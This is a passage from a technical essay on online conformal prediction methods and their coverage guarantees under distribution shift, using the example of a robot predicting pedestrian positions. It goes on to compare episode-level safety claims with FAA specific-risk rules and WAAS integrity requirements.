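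This is almost the same as the trivial predictor, except that the tenth set is a finite circle that is certain to miss rather than an empty set.

A less extreme version of this happens with real data. Liu and colleagues predicted the daily share price of American Express from 2008 to 2018, with a target miss rate of 5%. One of the methods they tested, DtACI, runs eight copies of ACI with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. Its intervals contained the price on 95.6% of days and never missed more than six days in a row. But at least one in ten of its intervals was infinite, and the same was true for Apple and Amazon.

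Another method, KT, sets its interval width with a betting scheme and never makes the interval infinite. It covered 92.0% of days for American Express but at one point missed 15 in a row. If misses were independent at this rate, the longest run in ten years would probably be about three. KT's longest runs for Apple, Amazon and Google were 16, 18 and 17 days. Its coverage of American Express over 100-day windows also fell below 75% in 2009 and 2015.

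On these data, a method could avoid both infinite intervals and long runs of misses. Liu and colleagues' own method issued no infinite intervals and missed at most four days in a row for American Express, with coverage of 93.2%. In general, though, no single algorithm can have an unbeatable trade-off between coverage and interval length on arbitrary sequences and also be optimal on exchangeable ones, as Srinivas (2025) proves in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*.

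Keeping the level above zero avoids infinite sets, but it undermines the guarantee just as capping the circle does. *SPLICE* (2026), which presents a method for filling gaps in time series, keeps the level between 0.001 and 0.999 and states a version of ACI's bound, but its proof adds up the updates as if these limits never took effect. If a set at level 0.001 can still miss, the level can stay at 0.001 while misses continue.

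### What can be said in ACI's defence

A fixed circle has no bound on excess misses, so even a bound of 202 is useful. When the robot's errors double, a fixed 6-centimetre circle misses 56% of the time, or about 337 times in a 600-step crossing. ACI misses at most 80 times if it starts the crossing at a level of 0.1, although many of its circles may be infinite. ACI's bound on excess misses needs no assumptions about the data and stays the same however long the run is, whereas the bound that Liu and colleagues prove for KT grows with the length of the run.

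On stable data, ACI also stays far from its worst case. If the miss probability equals the working level, the working level's typical distance from the target is √(γα(1 − α)/2). For γ = 0.005 this is 1.5 percentage points, which means the running total of misses typically strays from its target by only about three. With a perfectly calibrated method, whose misses are independent, the total would typically stray further than that after 100 steps, so ACI's miss count is steadier over long stretches of stable data.

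*SPLICE* similarly argues that the worst case requires an adversarial sequence of errors and that measured coverage is much closer to the target. This seems right about the full 202, but the quiet square example reaches 92 excess misses without an adversary. Gibbs and Candès's stock data are better evidence for the defence. The window identity would have allowed coverage over 500 days to fall to about 50%, but with their normalised score, coverage stayed within the range expected by chance.

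An engineer can shorten the bursts by choosing a larger step size. The table shows the effects for α = 0.1. The last column assumes stable data and a miss probability equal to the working level.

| Step size γ | Longest run of misses from level 0.1 | Longest run from level 1 | Most excess misses in any window | Typical distance of miss probability from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 223 | 202 | 1.5 points |
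| 0.02 | 6 | 56 | 52 | 3 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 23 | 22 | about 5 points |

Going from the first row to the last cuts the longest runs by a factor of eight to ten, but makes the miss probability fluctuate about three times as much when the distribution hasn't changed. The method also issues infinite sets sooner, as in the earlier eight-step example, which used γ = 0.05. Credit builds up faster as well, because the level climbs from 0.1 to 1 in 180 successes instead of 1,800.

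Another option is to cap the level at 0.1. With γ = 0.005, the cap would limit the excess to about 21 misses in every window, because quiet periods could no longer allow for extra misses later. But the circle would be larger than necessary whenever the square was quiet, and the long-run miss rate could settle below 10%.

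## Methods that control errors over shorter periods

The best step size for ACI depends on how fast the data are changing, which nobody knows in advance. Later methods tune the step size as they run, predict upcoming errors, or revise the list of past scores after a shift. A few have guarantees for a window of w steps, but deriving coverage guarantees from these requires assumptions about the data.

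### Several step sizes at once

DtACI is the method whose intervals for American Express were infinite at least one time in ten. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, designed it so that users would not have to choose a step size. It runs eight copies of ACI, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128, and uses the weighted average of their levels. After each outcome, copies with a higher quantile loss lose more of their weight. DtACI then takes a small fraction of the total weight and shares it equally among the copies. Without this sharing, a copy that had done badly for an hour would have almost no weight left and would take a long time to regain it once conditions suited its step size.

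In one simulation, the mean of the data jumped back and forth, by small amounts in the first and last thirds of the run and by large amounts in the middle. DtACI raised its average step size in the middle third and lowered it afterwards. AgACI, an older method that weights all past performance about equally, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it. When the data did not change, AgACI did slightly better, because DtACI never stops making small adjustments.

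The guarantee concerns regret, which is a method's total quantile loss minus that of a benchmark chosen in hindsight. Here the benchmark is the sequence of right levels, at which the miss probability would be exactly α at every step. Over any window of w steps, DtACI's average regret is at most of order

√(log w / w) + √(V/w),

where V is the total distance the right level moves during the window. This bound doesn't need the hidden Markov chain that Gibbs and Candès assumed in their earlier theorem about ACI. But the user has to pick w in advance, because the best settings for the weights depend on it. Gibbs and Candès used 500.

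### Why low regret does not imply coverage

Suppose every prediction error is exactly 6 centimetres and the robot's radius at step t is 6 − 1/√t centimetres, so every outcome is a miss. The best constant radius is 6 centimetres, which has zero loss, while the robot's loss at step t is 0.9/√t. Over 600 steps this adds up to less than 44 centimetres, or under a millimetre per step, and the average keeps shrinking as the run gets longer. The robot therefore has very low regret even though its miss rate is 100%.

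Liu and colleagues describe the mirror image of this example, in which the radius is always slightly too large and never misses. In both cases the quantile loss depends on how far the radius is from the error, whereas coverage depends only on which side it is on. (For a robot, missing by half a millimetre is probably harmless. But a safety claim stated in terms of coverage would still be false.)

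Liu and colleagues also identify a stronger quantity, linearised regret, which does imply coverage when kept small. It replaces each difference in loss with the slope of the loss at the chosen radius, multiplied by the distance to the benchmark radius. In the example, the slope is −0.9 at every step, so the linearised regret against a radius of 7 centimetres grows by at least 0.9 per step. A method can keep linearised regret small against every benchmark only if its slopes nearly cancel, and they cancel exactly when the miss rate equals α. This guarantees coverage over the whole run, but not within a chosen window.

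Gibbs and Candès need two assumptions about the data to get from low regret to local coverage. The first is that, given the past, the outcome's rank has a probability density of at least p everywhere. Then a level that is δ away from the right one adds at least pδ²/2 to the expected loss, so low regret means that the level is usually close to the right one. The second is that a small change in the level changes the miss probability by at most L times as much. This fails in the example, where all the errors have the same size and a tiny change in the radius takes the miss probability from 0 to 1.

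Even with these assumptions, the guarantee is weak. In the best case, the right level never moves and the miss probability equals the working level, so that p = L = 1. For w = 500, the inequalities behind the theorem still allow a typical gap of about 45 percentage points between the miss probability and its target. Reducing the gap to five points would take a window of about three million steps, or three and a half days for the robot. DtACI surely does better than that in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it.

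DtACI also has a weaker long-run guarantee than ACI. With constant weight settings, its long-run miss rate can differ slightly from α, though Gibbs and Candès found the bias too small to matter in their examples. Letting the settings shrink towards zero removes the bias but gives old data more influence, so the method adapts more slowly.

### Every window length at once

Bhatnagar and colleagues developed SAOCP, which does not require a window length. It starts a new copy of an adaptive rule at every step, and each copy runs for a number of steps proportional to the largest power of two that divides its starting step. With a multiplier of 8, for example, a copy that starts at an odd-numbered step lasts 8 steps, and one that starts at step 96 lasts 256. Copies of different ages run at the same time, and SAOCP weights them by how well they have done since they started.

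SAOCP responds quickly because of its young copies. Each copy starts from the latest radius and adjusts it in steps that shrink as the copy gets older. A copy's first step moves its radius by D/√3, where D is the largest possible error, which the user must know. That step is more than half the full range, so after a sudden shift some recent copy is likely to reach a suitable radius soon.

SAOCP's regret bound holds for all window lengths at once. Over any window of w steps, its regret against the best constant radius for that window is at most 15D√(w(log T + 1)), where T is the number of steps in the whole run. This rate is close to the best possible, but the constant is large. In an hour of driving, or 36,000 steps, the bound for a one-minute window of 600 steps is about 2.1D per step. The loss of any radius between 0 and D is at most 0.9D per step, so the bound gives no information about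 a one-minute crossing. It becomes informative only for windows longer than about 3,200 steps.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also prove a bound on coverage in every window, under assumptions about the distribution of the errors. In the most favourable case, and if the right radius stays constant, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks like w^(−1/4) for a window of length w, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the gap requires a window sixteen times as long.

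Their measurements are more encouraging. They ran several methods on thousands of series from the M4 forecasting competition, with 120 test steps per series and a target miss rate of 10%. For each series they found the 20-step window whose miss rate was furthest from the target, and the table gives the average of these distances in percentage points. The DtACI column is for an early version that adjusts the radius directly.

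| Data and forecasting model | Split conformal | DtACI | SAOCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, boosted trees | 25 | 16 | 14 |
| Hourly, ARIMA | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Hourly, Prophet | 36 | 14 | 14 |
| Daily, boosted trees | 47 | 24 | 21 |
| Daily, ARIMA | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| Daily, Prophet | 61 | 21 | 17 |

A window with no misses is only 10 points from the target, so values above 10 come from windows with too many misses. A distance of 14 points means about five misses in 20 steps, and 61 points means about fourteen. If every step independently had a miss probability of exactly 10%, chance alone would still produce an average of roughly 13 points. SAOCP is close to this on two hourly rows. On the daily data, its worst windows are clearly worse than chance, though much better than those of split conformal prediction when the forecasting model is poor.

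Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested an image classifier on pictures that switched between clean and heavily corrupted every 500 images. SAOCP was among the methods that stayed closest to 90% coverage, and its advantage was largest just after the switches. A simpler method did about as well there. It runs a single copy of the same rule throughout, with steps that keep shrinking. The bound on its long-run coverage gap shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4), much more slowly than ACI's 1/T.

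### Forecasting the next error

All of these methods wait for misses before they widen the sets. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues named after a standard type of feedback controller, can also widen them in advance. It sets the next threshold by

q_{t+1} = q̂_{t+1} + r_t(total excess misses so far),

where q̂_{t+1} is a forecast of the next threshold and r_t is a correction that grows with the running total. The forecast can come from any model that uses past data. For the robot, a second model might learn that prediction errors grow when the light fades, and enlarge the circle at dusk before the first miss.

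Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, made four weeks ahead with a target coverage of 80%. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble forecast missed in 8 of 10 weeks, while the intervals from conformal PID control missed in 3. The second model had learned from forecasting errors in all fifty states, many of which had their winter wave at about the same time. Ten weeks in one state is little evidence, but the results for New York and Texas were similar. In a test on electricity demand, the second model picked up a daily pattern in the main forecaster's errors.

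The guarantee is still about the long run, and it holds for any forecast, even a useless one, because the correction eventually outweighs the forecast. How soon this happens depends on a function h that the user chooses. If the correction is large enough to force a success once the number of excess misses reaches c·h(t), then the gap between the miss rate over T steps and its target is at most (c·h(T) + 1)/T. Within any window of those steps, the number of excess misses is at most 2(c·h(T) + 1).

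In the main experiments, the correction allowed a number of excess misses proportional to t/log t, which grows almost as fast as the number of steps, t. With the constant in the formula set to 1, the permitted excess after an hour of driving is about 5,400 misses, or 15% of all steps. The theorem therefore explains very little of the good results in California, which come from the forecasts and the usual behaviour of the correction. A scorecasting model also doesn't help with a shift that it has no way to predict.

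### Checking each radius separately

One criticism of ACI is that its level may swing between far too high and far too low, with good average coverage only because the errors cancel. Multivalid prediction addresses this by requiring correct coverage within each group of steps that used the same threshold. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that this rules out randomising between full and empty sets, since full sets always cover the outcome and empty sets never do.

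*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) extends the requirement to groups of inputs, even when an adversary chooses the data. The method sorts its thresholds into a fixed number of buckets, and coverage must be close to the target for each combination of group and bucket. If children are one of the groups, the robot can no longer miss half of them and compensate by missing fewer adults. For a combination that occurs n times, the permitted gap between coverage and the target shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a faster rate, because even sets with exactly the right miss probability would show chance variation of that size.

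But the n steps need not be consecutive. Suppose the robot uses a 6-centimetre circle throughout a 600-step crossing, and the circle covers the first 540 outcomes but misses the last 60. Coverage at that radius is 90%, which meets the requirement even though every prediction in the last six seconds failed. In the simulations of Gibbs and Candès, a multivalid method did well on stable data but hardly adapted when the distribution shifted. The method picks the threshold with the best historical record, and new outcomes change that record slowly when the history is long.

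### Counting misses in a row

A more direct way to discourage bursts is to make them count for more. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, generalise ACI by replacing the miss indicator with a loss l_t. Their rule is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(l_t − r),

where a larger θ gives a larger set and r is the acceptable average loss. For a camera that estimates the distance to every pixel, the loss could be the share of pixels whose true distance falls outside its interval. The average loss approaches r at a rate of 1/T for any data. The proof requires a bounded loss, and a θ that leads to a full set when high enough and an empty set when low enough.

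The loss can also depend on earlier steps, so it can penalise consecutive misses. Suppose l_t is 0 after a success, 1 after a first miss, 2 after a second miss in a row, and so on. If misses were independent with probability 10%, this counter would average 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, which is a natural choice for r.

The theorem alone does little to limit bursts, because it controls only the counter's average. Over an hour, an average of 0.111 allows a total of 4,000, and a single run of 88 misses accounts for 3,916. The update rule limits bursts more. With ACI's working level and γ = 0.005, the first miss lowers the level by 0.0044, the second by 0.0094 and the third by 0.0144. The longest possible run falls from 23 misses to 6 if the level starts at 0.1, and from 223 to 20 if it starts at 1. However, the level overshoots, and after the run of 20 it takes about 70 infinite sets to bring it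 back to zero.

Feldman and colleagues also measure the average length of a run of misses, which is 1.11 when misses are independent and occur 10% of the time. An average of 1, the lowest possible, isn't ideal because it would mean that no miss ever followed another, so the sets just after a miss would have to be larger than necessary.

Their theorem lets the designer choose how θ affects the size of the set. The margin can, for example, grow exponentially in θ, so that each further miss widens the set by more than the last. This makes the method react faster without changing the long-run guarantee.

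### What a tight long-run limit costs on stable data

A stricter limit on the running total of misses might also shorten bursts, but Gui and colleagues showed that it can increase disagreements with an ideal predictor, even on stable data. A disagreement is a step on which the outcome falls inside one predictor's set but not the other's. If the excess or shortfall of misses after T steps may never exceed κT^(1−β), the smallest achievable number of disagreements grows like T^max(1/2, β).

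The ideal predictor's chance variation explains the change at β = 1/2. With α = 0.1, its number of misses after 250,000 steps has a standard deviation of 150. For κ = 0.5, the permitted excess at that point is about 3,000 misses if β = 0.3, so the limit almost never matters. If β = 0.7, the permitted excess is only 21, so a method has to keep intervening to stay within it.

The proof that this requires at least T^β disagreements divides the run into blocks of about T^(2−2β) steps. Each block is long enough for the ideal predictor's total to deviate by more than the limit allows, which forces about T^(1−β) disagreements. There are about T^(2β−1) blocks, so the total is about T^β.

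Gui and colleagues' own rule, truncation, achieves the best rate by forcing a full or an empty set only when the running total is about to leave its permitted range. The split conformal calculation still uses every observation, including those from steps where truncation replaced its set.

ACI can meet the same limit if its step size decays like t^(−(1−β)). For β below one half, the threshold then converges to the right value on independent data from a fixed distribution, which it never does with a constant step. But ACI moves its threshold after every outcome, even when the threshold is already right, so the threshold stays about the square root of the current step size away from the right value. Summed over T steps, these distances grow like T^((1+β)/2), which is worse than truncation for every β between 0 and 1.

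| β | Permitted excess after 250,000 steps (κ = 0.5) | Disagreement with truncation | Disagreement with ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 3,000 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | 250 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | 21 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

Gui and colleagues checked these rates in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each. Every truncated run stayed within its limits. With β = 0.3, truncation added almost nothing to the disagreement of plain split conformal prediction. With β = 0.5 and 0.7, the disagreement it added grew at about the predicted rates. To compare truncation with ACI, they gave both methods the same guarantee (κ = 2) and started ACI at exactly the right threshold. ACI still accumulated disagreement faster for all three values of β.

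The data in these simulations never shifted, and truncation looks much less attractive when they do. Suppose the robot's errors double after 250,000 steps, with β = 0.3, κ = 0.5 and a running total near zero. The split conformal list is almost entirely old scores, so the circle barely changes and misses 56% of the time. The first full set would come after about 6,500 steps, or 11 minutes, when the excess reached 3,000. With β = 0.7, it would come after about five seconds. Either way, roughly four out of five sets would then have to be full while the list remained out of date. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while still meeting such a limit.

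The deliberately empty sets are even stranger, because an empty set means predicting that the pedestrian will be nowhere, which no safety engineer would want. Gui and colleagues also analyse different limits on excess misses and excess successes. If the limit on successes is loose enough never to apply, no empty sets occur, and the best cost grows only like √T however tight the limit on misses is.

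This one-sided version can require fairly few full sets. An ideal predictor that had to keep its excess at or below about one miss would need roughly 1,200 full sets in 250,000 steps, or one in 200. But long-run coverage may exceed 90%, and earlier successes can still offset a later burst of misses.

### Recovering from an abrupt change

The methods described so far mostly adjust a threshold or a level. Two methods from 2026 change the underlying scores, which may matter more when a shift is sudden.

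When a predictor keeps learning, its calibration list becomes outdated, because each score is the error of whichever version of the model was current at the time. After a shift, the list may therefore contain large errors from a model that has since improved. Jun and Ohn's method, RetroAdj, recomputes every score in a recent window with the latest model, leaving out each data point in turn so that the model isn't tested on a point it has learned from. It then adjusts the level with ACI or one of its variants.

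Refitting the model for every point would be slow, but a shortcut exists for models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes. With a window of 250 points, it reduces the time per update from 2.9 seconds to 1.4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot. Ordinary neural networks can't use the shortcut because their predictions don't take this form.

In one simulation, the relation between ten inputs and the outcome changed abruptly at step 251 of 1,000. When both used the same kind of model and plain ACI, the usual method covered 95.5% of outcomes, while RetroAdj covered 90.5% and its intervals were 30% narrower. The usual method's extra coverage probably came from large errors that stayed on its list long after the model had relearned. RetroAdj's coverage stayed almost constant on the AIG share price, where the coverage of three other methods dropped sharply.

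Jun and Ohn define fast adaptation as a short time until coverage returns to its target. But they measure local coverage over 250 steps, so ten misses in a row lower it by only four percentage points. Their results show good recovery on that scale, but can't show what happens in the first second or two. They prove the same long-run guarantee as ACI.

*Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (Lai and Raskutti, 2026) keeps the old scores but gives more weight to those from inputs similar to the current one. If a running child were in front of the robot, the circle would depend mainly on past errors for other running children. An ACI update then adjusts the level, so the sets respond to both the current input and recent misses.

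One test of the localised method used a series in which each value was 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, until the factor switched to −0.8 halfway through. The predictor continued to use the old factor. After the switch, its error was about 1.6 times the previous value, plus noise, so the right interval was wide after values far from zero and narrow after values near zero. Split conformal prediction recovered slowly and covered 86.9% of outcomes over the whole test. ACI reached 90.0% by widening all its intervals. The localised method also reached its target, with substantially narrower intervals on average. On real data from periods of high stock market volatility, ACI and the localised method both covered 89.0% of outcomes, and the localised intervals were 8% narrower.

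The localised method keeps its level between 0 and 1 and never issues an infinite set. Lai and Raskutti handle the consequences more carefully than *SPLICE* does. Whenever a miss would have pushed the level below zero, they record the amount cut off, and they include the sum of these amounts in their formula for the long-run miss rate. The miss rate is guaranteed not to exceed the target in the long run only if this sum grows more slowly than the number of steps. An operator can track the sum while the system runs, and a rapid increase would show that even the widest available sets are failing. Lai and Raskutti leave stronger local guarantees to future work.

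### The next step

A short argument shows that no method, including these, can bound the probability of a miss at the next step on arbitrary data while keeping its prediction sets informative.

If a method must keep this probability at or below 10% whatever the pedestrian does, its set must contain each point in the square with probability at least 90%, because without assumptions nothing in the past record rules out any point as the pedestrian's next position. If the past completely determines the set, the set must therefore contain the whole square. If the method chooses its set at random, the expected area must still be at least 90% of the square. The trivial predictor, which covers the whole square nine times in ten, at random, and nothing otherwise, achieves this minimum, so no method that meets the requirement can have a smaller expected area.

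A useful guarantee for the next step therefore needs an assumption about how the data can change. Liang and colleagues assume independent observations with either a limited number of sudden changes or a limited total amount of drift. Even then, they bound only the sum of the expected coverage gaps over all steps. The miss probability can still be as high as 1 at the first step after a sudden change.

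## What a claim about one episode requires

A safety case for the robot has to be based on how many crossings contain a miss. Coverage guarantees concern the average miss rate over steps, which does not by itself determine that number.

Suppose a fleet completes many episodes of N steps each and misses on a share α of all steps. The share of episodes with at least one miss is lowest, at α, when the misses fill some episodes entirely and leave the rest clean. It is highest, at Nα or 1, whichever is smaller, when the misses are spread over as many episodes as possible. With α = 0.01 and N = 100, the range is 1% to 100%. Independent misses would give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

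Where the share falls in this range depends on how strongly the misses cluster. If m is the average number of misses in episodes that have any, the share is exactly Nα/m. To claim a low share, an engineer would have to show that m is large. ACI's guarantee doesn't establish this, because it can also hold when misses are spread evenly.

At the usual target miss rate of 10%, the robot makes about 60 misses in a 600-step crossing. If misses are independent, the chance of a crossing with none is less than one in 10^27. The average miss rate would have to be 1 in 600,000 to ensure, on its own, that at most one crossing in 1,000 contains a miss. An engineer could give ACI that target, but it would then take 599,999 successes to offset each miss. If the working level started at the target, a single miss would make the circle infinite for about a thousand crossings.

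### One miss or several in a row

Clustered misses can be better or worse than scattered ones, depending on what causes harm. The robot replans every tenth of a second, so it may be able to recover from a single miss but not from five in a row. The table compares four patterns of misses, all with α = 0.01 and N = 100.

| Pattern of misses | Episodes with at least one miss | Episodes with at least five misses in a row |
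|---|---|---|
| Some episodes miss at every step, the rest never | 1% | 1% |
| One run of exactly five in each affected episode | 20% | 20% |
| Independent | 63% | about 1 in 100 million |
| Exactly one in every episode | 100% | none |

A safety case has to define the harmful event before anyone can work out its probability, because the worst pattern of misses depends on that definition. If one miss is enough to cause harm, the even spread in the last row is the worst pattern. If harm takes five misses in a row, the even spread is harmless and the runs of exactly five are worst.

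A miss also need not lead to a collision. The planner of Lindemann and colleagues keeps the robot away from each pedestrian's predicted position by a safety distance plus the radius of the circle. A pedestrian inside the circle is therefore at least the safety distance from the robot, which makes an episode without misses safe. An episode with misses can also be safe, because a pedestrian outside the circle may have stepped away from the robot rather than towards it.

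This argument assumes that the planner finds a permitted move at every step. If it sometimes doesn't, the chance of coming too close is at most δ (the allowed probability of any miss in the episode) plus the chance that the planner gets stuck.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated self-driving car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to someone in one of 100 runs, which they compare with a permitted rate of 5%. But each run had 60 steps, and they had only enough calibration data to divide the 5% among 30 steps, so the permitted chances add up to 10% over a full run. They also let the planner relax its constraints so that it would always find a move. The planner's behaviour is encouraging, but the experiment isn't a strict test of the theorem. One bad run in 100 could also occur with a true rate of nearly 5%.

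### A crash ends the episode

ACI offsets earlier misses with extra successes. But a collision ends the crossing, and no later success makes up for it.

A crash can happen only once per episode, so m is always 1 and crashes are always at the upper end of the range. Suppose ten of 100 crossings end in a crash halfway through. The fleet then records ten crashes in 57,000 steps, so more than 99.98% of steps are crash-free even though 10% of crossings end in a crash.

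Let h_t be the probability of a crash at step t, given that the robot has got that far. The probability of completing the crossing is

(1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_N).

No factor is above 1, so a very safe step late in the crossing cannot raise the product. If the h_t add up to H, the probability of a crash lies between 1 − e^(−H) and H. For H = 0.5, that is between 39% and 50%, however the risk is spread over the steps.

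Coverage given the past is useful for a safety case because, if the probability of a miss at each step stays below some limit whatever has happened so far, the sum of these limits bounds the probability of any miss during the episode. A limit on the long-run share of misses gives no such bound. But no method can bound the next step's miss probability on arbitrary data and still produce informative prediction sets, so a claim about one episode needs an assumption about how episodes are generated.

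### Calibrating on the largest error in each episode

If new episodes follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, dividing the permitted failure probability among the steps works but is wasteful. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies the idea to a robot that balances on a ball, notes that covering the whole planning horizon this way requires larger radii. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the approach naive and instead gives each trajectory a single score.

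The simplest such score is the largest error at any step of the episode. The recipe computes this score for each of the n recorded walks, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the radius for every step. A new crossing has no misses exactly when its largest error is within that radius, which has probability at least 1 − δ by the usual argument about ranks.

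Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, not the errors within them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) relies on this to set an alarm threshold for a two-armed robot from the maximum smoothed score in each trajectory.

For a 600-step crossing with δ = 0.05, the whole-episode recipe needs 19 recorded walks, whereas dividing the probability among the steps took at least 11,999. In general, the whole-episode recipe needs at least (1 − δ)/δ episodes, so a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 requires 999. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives the same formula.

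With exactly 999 walks, the radius is the largest error, so one person who stumbled in front of the camera could set it for everybody. The guarantee is also only marginal. For independent walks, the chance that a particular robot's true failure probability exceeds 1 in 1,000 is 0.999^999, or about 37%. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure that this robot meets the limit needs 2,995 walks, again using the largest error, and that number is probably more relevant to a safety case.

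Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a circle with a radius of 6 centimetres misses on 10% of steps. A circle with no misses in 999 of 1,000 crossings needs a radius of about 14.4 centimetres if errors at different steps are independent, or 10.4 centimetres if the error stays the same throughout a crossing. Either radius would be quite manageable, but real errors may have much heavier tails than a bell curve.

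A single radius for all steps can also be unnecessarily large for the easier steps, because the hardest step determines it. Predictions one second ahead are usually much worse than predictions a tenth of a second ahead. Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, multiply the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum. The radius at each step is then the final threshold divided by that step's weight, so difficult steps can have small weights and large circles. They choose the weights on one set of trajectories and calibrate on another, because using the same set for both would fit the weights to the calibration trajectories and make their scores misleadingly small.

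A planner can undermine the guarantee by choosing among predictions. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates a tube around a robot's whole predicted motion and notes that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for every candidate the planner considers. If the planner compares 100 plans and keeps the one that looks safest, it will tend to pick one whose prediction is too optimistic, so the chosen plan is not exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. A union bound over all 100 candidates would limit each to a failure probability of δ/100, which requires at least 99,999 calibration episodes for δ = 0.001.

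### What a shift does to the episode guarantee

The whole-episode guarantee no longer holds when new episodes stop resembling the recorded ones. If prediction errors double, the failure rate can rise far above the claimed 1 in 1,000 crossings. With independent errors, the 14.4-centimetre circle now misses on about 3.6% of steps, or 22 times per crossing, so practically every crossing contains a miss. If the error stays the same throughout a crossing, the 10.4-centimetre circle fails on 18% of crossings.

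Even a rare shift can make failure much more likely. If one crossing in 100 takes place in a football crowd that the recordings did not include, and the circle always fails there, the overall failure probability rises to 1.1%, eleven times the claimed 0.1%.

Making the circle robust in advance is difficult at such low probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so a shift of distance 0.001 can raise the failure probability by 0.001. To keep the failure probability within 1 in 1,000 under every such shift, the circle must have a failure probability of zero under the original distribution. Without further assumptions, it must therefore be infinite.

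Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need exchangeable episodes, but it gives no useful bound on the probability that the next crossing contains a miss.

### Average and specific risk in aircraft certification

Aircraft regulators have long had to decide when an average is good enough, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses one for airliners. Its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is based on the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour, which is the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total flying hours. The limit is about one in a billion for a catastrophic condition, which would usually destroy the aeroplane.

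The FAA describes a design that meets the numerical limits as providing "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A single failure must also not be catastrophic, and designers must generally assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. They also have to look for common causes that could disable a system and its backup together.

The guidance also restricts what the average may cover. If a failure matters only during certain phases of flight, its risk must meet the limit under those conditions. For example, if an aeroplane's flights average ten hours and a failure matters only during landing, averaging over the flight would permit a probability of ten in a billion per landing, but the FAA permits only one in a billion. Similarly, the analysis should usually assign a probability of 1 to encountering a condition that the aeroplane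 is designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility, although the FAA accepts lower figures for some conditions. By the same logic, a robot designed to work at dusk should be safe enough at dusk, however safe its crossings are at noon.

The FAA calls this kind of risk specific risk. When the FAA (2006) commissioned an industry working group on the subject, it distinguished average risk from the risk to an aeroplane under certain conditions, such as after a latent failure, which nobody detects when it happens. The group found in 2010 that authorities had been negotiating limits for the remaining risk case by case, with values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Its members did not fully agree on a replacement, and their report includes seven dissenting opinions on latent failures.

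In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA made specific risk a binding requirement. The rule covers catastrophes that result from two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. Designers must first eliminate such combinations where practical. The FAA gives the example of the Lauda Air Flight 004 crash, after which it required a third lock on the thrust reversers so that a catastrophe would take three failures instead of two.

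Where designers can't eliminate the combination, the rule sets two limits in addition to the one on average risk. The probability of the hidden failure may be at most 1 in 1,000, and once it has occurred, the probability of the remaining failure may be at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Suppose the hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour. Their product is one in a billion, so the average risk is acceptable. But once an aeroplane has the hidden failure, its risk of crashing is ten times what the rule allows, so the design fails. The limit on average risk is still needed, because a design exactly at both of the other limits would have an average risk of ten in a billion, which is too high.

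An undetected distribution shift closely resembles a latent failure, because the robot keeps driving with a circle that is too small without anyone knowing. Averaging over all its crossings, most of which came before the shift, would hide the risk on the crossings after it.

### One landing approach at a time

Satellite navigation is an even closer parallel, because its safety requirement concerns a set that must contain the truth. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) corrects GPS positions for aircraft in the United States and supplies confidence bounds for the remaining error. The aircraft uses these bounds to compute a protection level, a limit that the true position error should not exceed. The protection level corresponds to the robot's radius, and an error beyond it is a miss.

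Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, explain that such an error may occur in at most about one landing approach in 10 million. This limit applies to each approach, even at the worst time and place at which the system is declared available. Lower risk at other airports or at other times of day does not justify exceeding it.

A limit for each approach is puzzling if taken literally, because any particular approach either has an excessive error or doesn't. Walter and colleagues resolve this by imagining many users under essentially the same conditions and asking what fraction of them would have an error beyond the protection level. The difficult part is deciding which conditions count as the same. They allow averaging over a dangerous condition only if it is both rare and random. A condition that someone could predict, measure or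 encounter repeatedly through their own habits needs its own calculation. For the robot, the average could include a pedestrian's sudden stumble but not dusk, because a person who walks home through the square every evening would face the higher risk every time.

Calibration data alone cannot establish a probability as small as the one required. Whole-episode conformal calibration at 1 in 10 million would need 9,999,999 exchangeable approaches, but the satellites and the atmosphere keep changing. The WAAS experts relied instead on threat models, which describe the events that could cause a large error and how likely those events are. The experts supported these models with physical knowledge, simulations and data from extreme conditions.

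Walter and colleagues also show why data from mostly calm conditions can mislead. They simulate 2,900 errors from one bell curve and 100 from another that is twice as wide. Near the centre, the combined sample looks much like a single bell curve. But an error of at least five standard deviations of the first curve is about 700 times as likely under the mixture as under the first curve alone.

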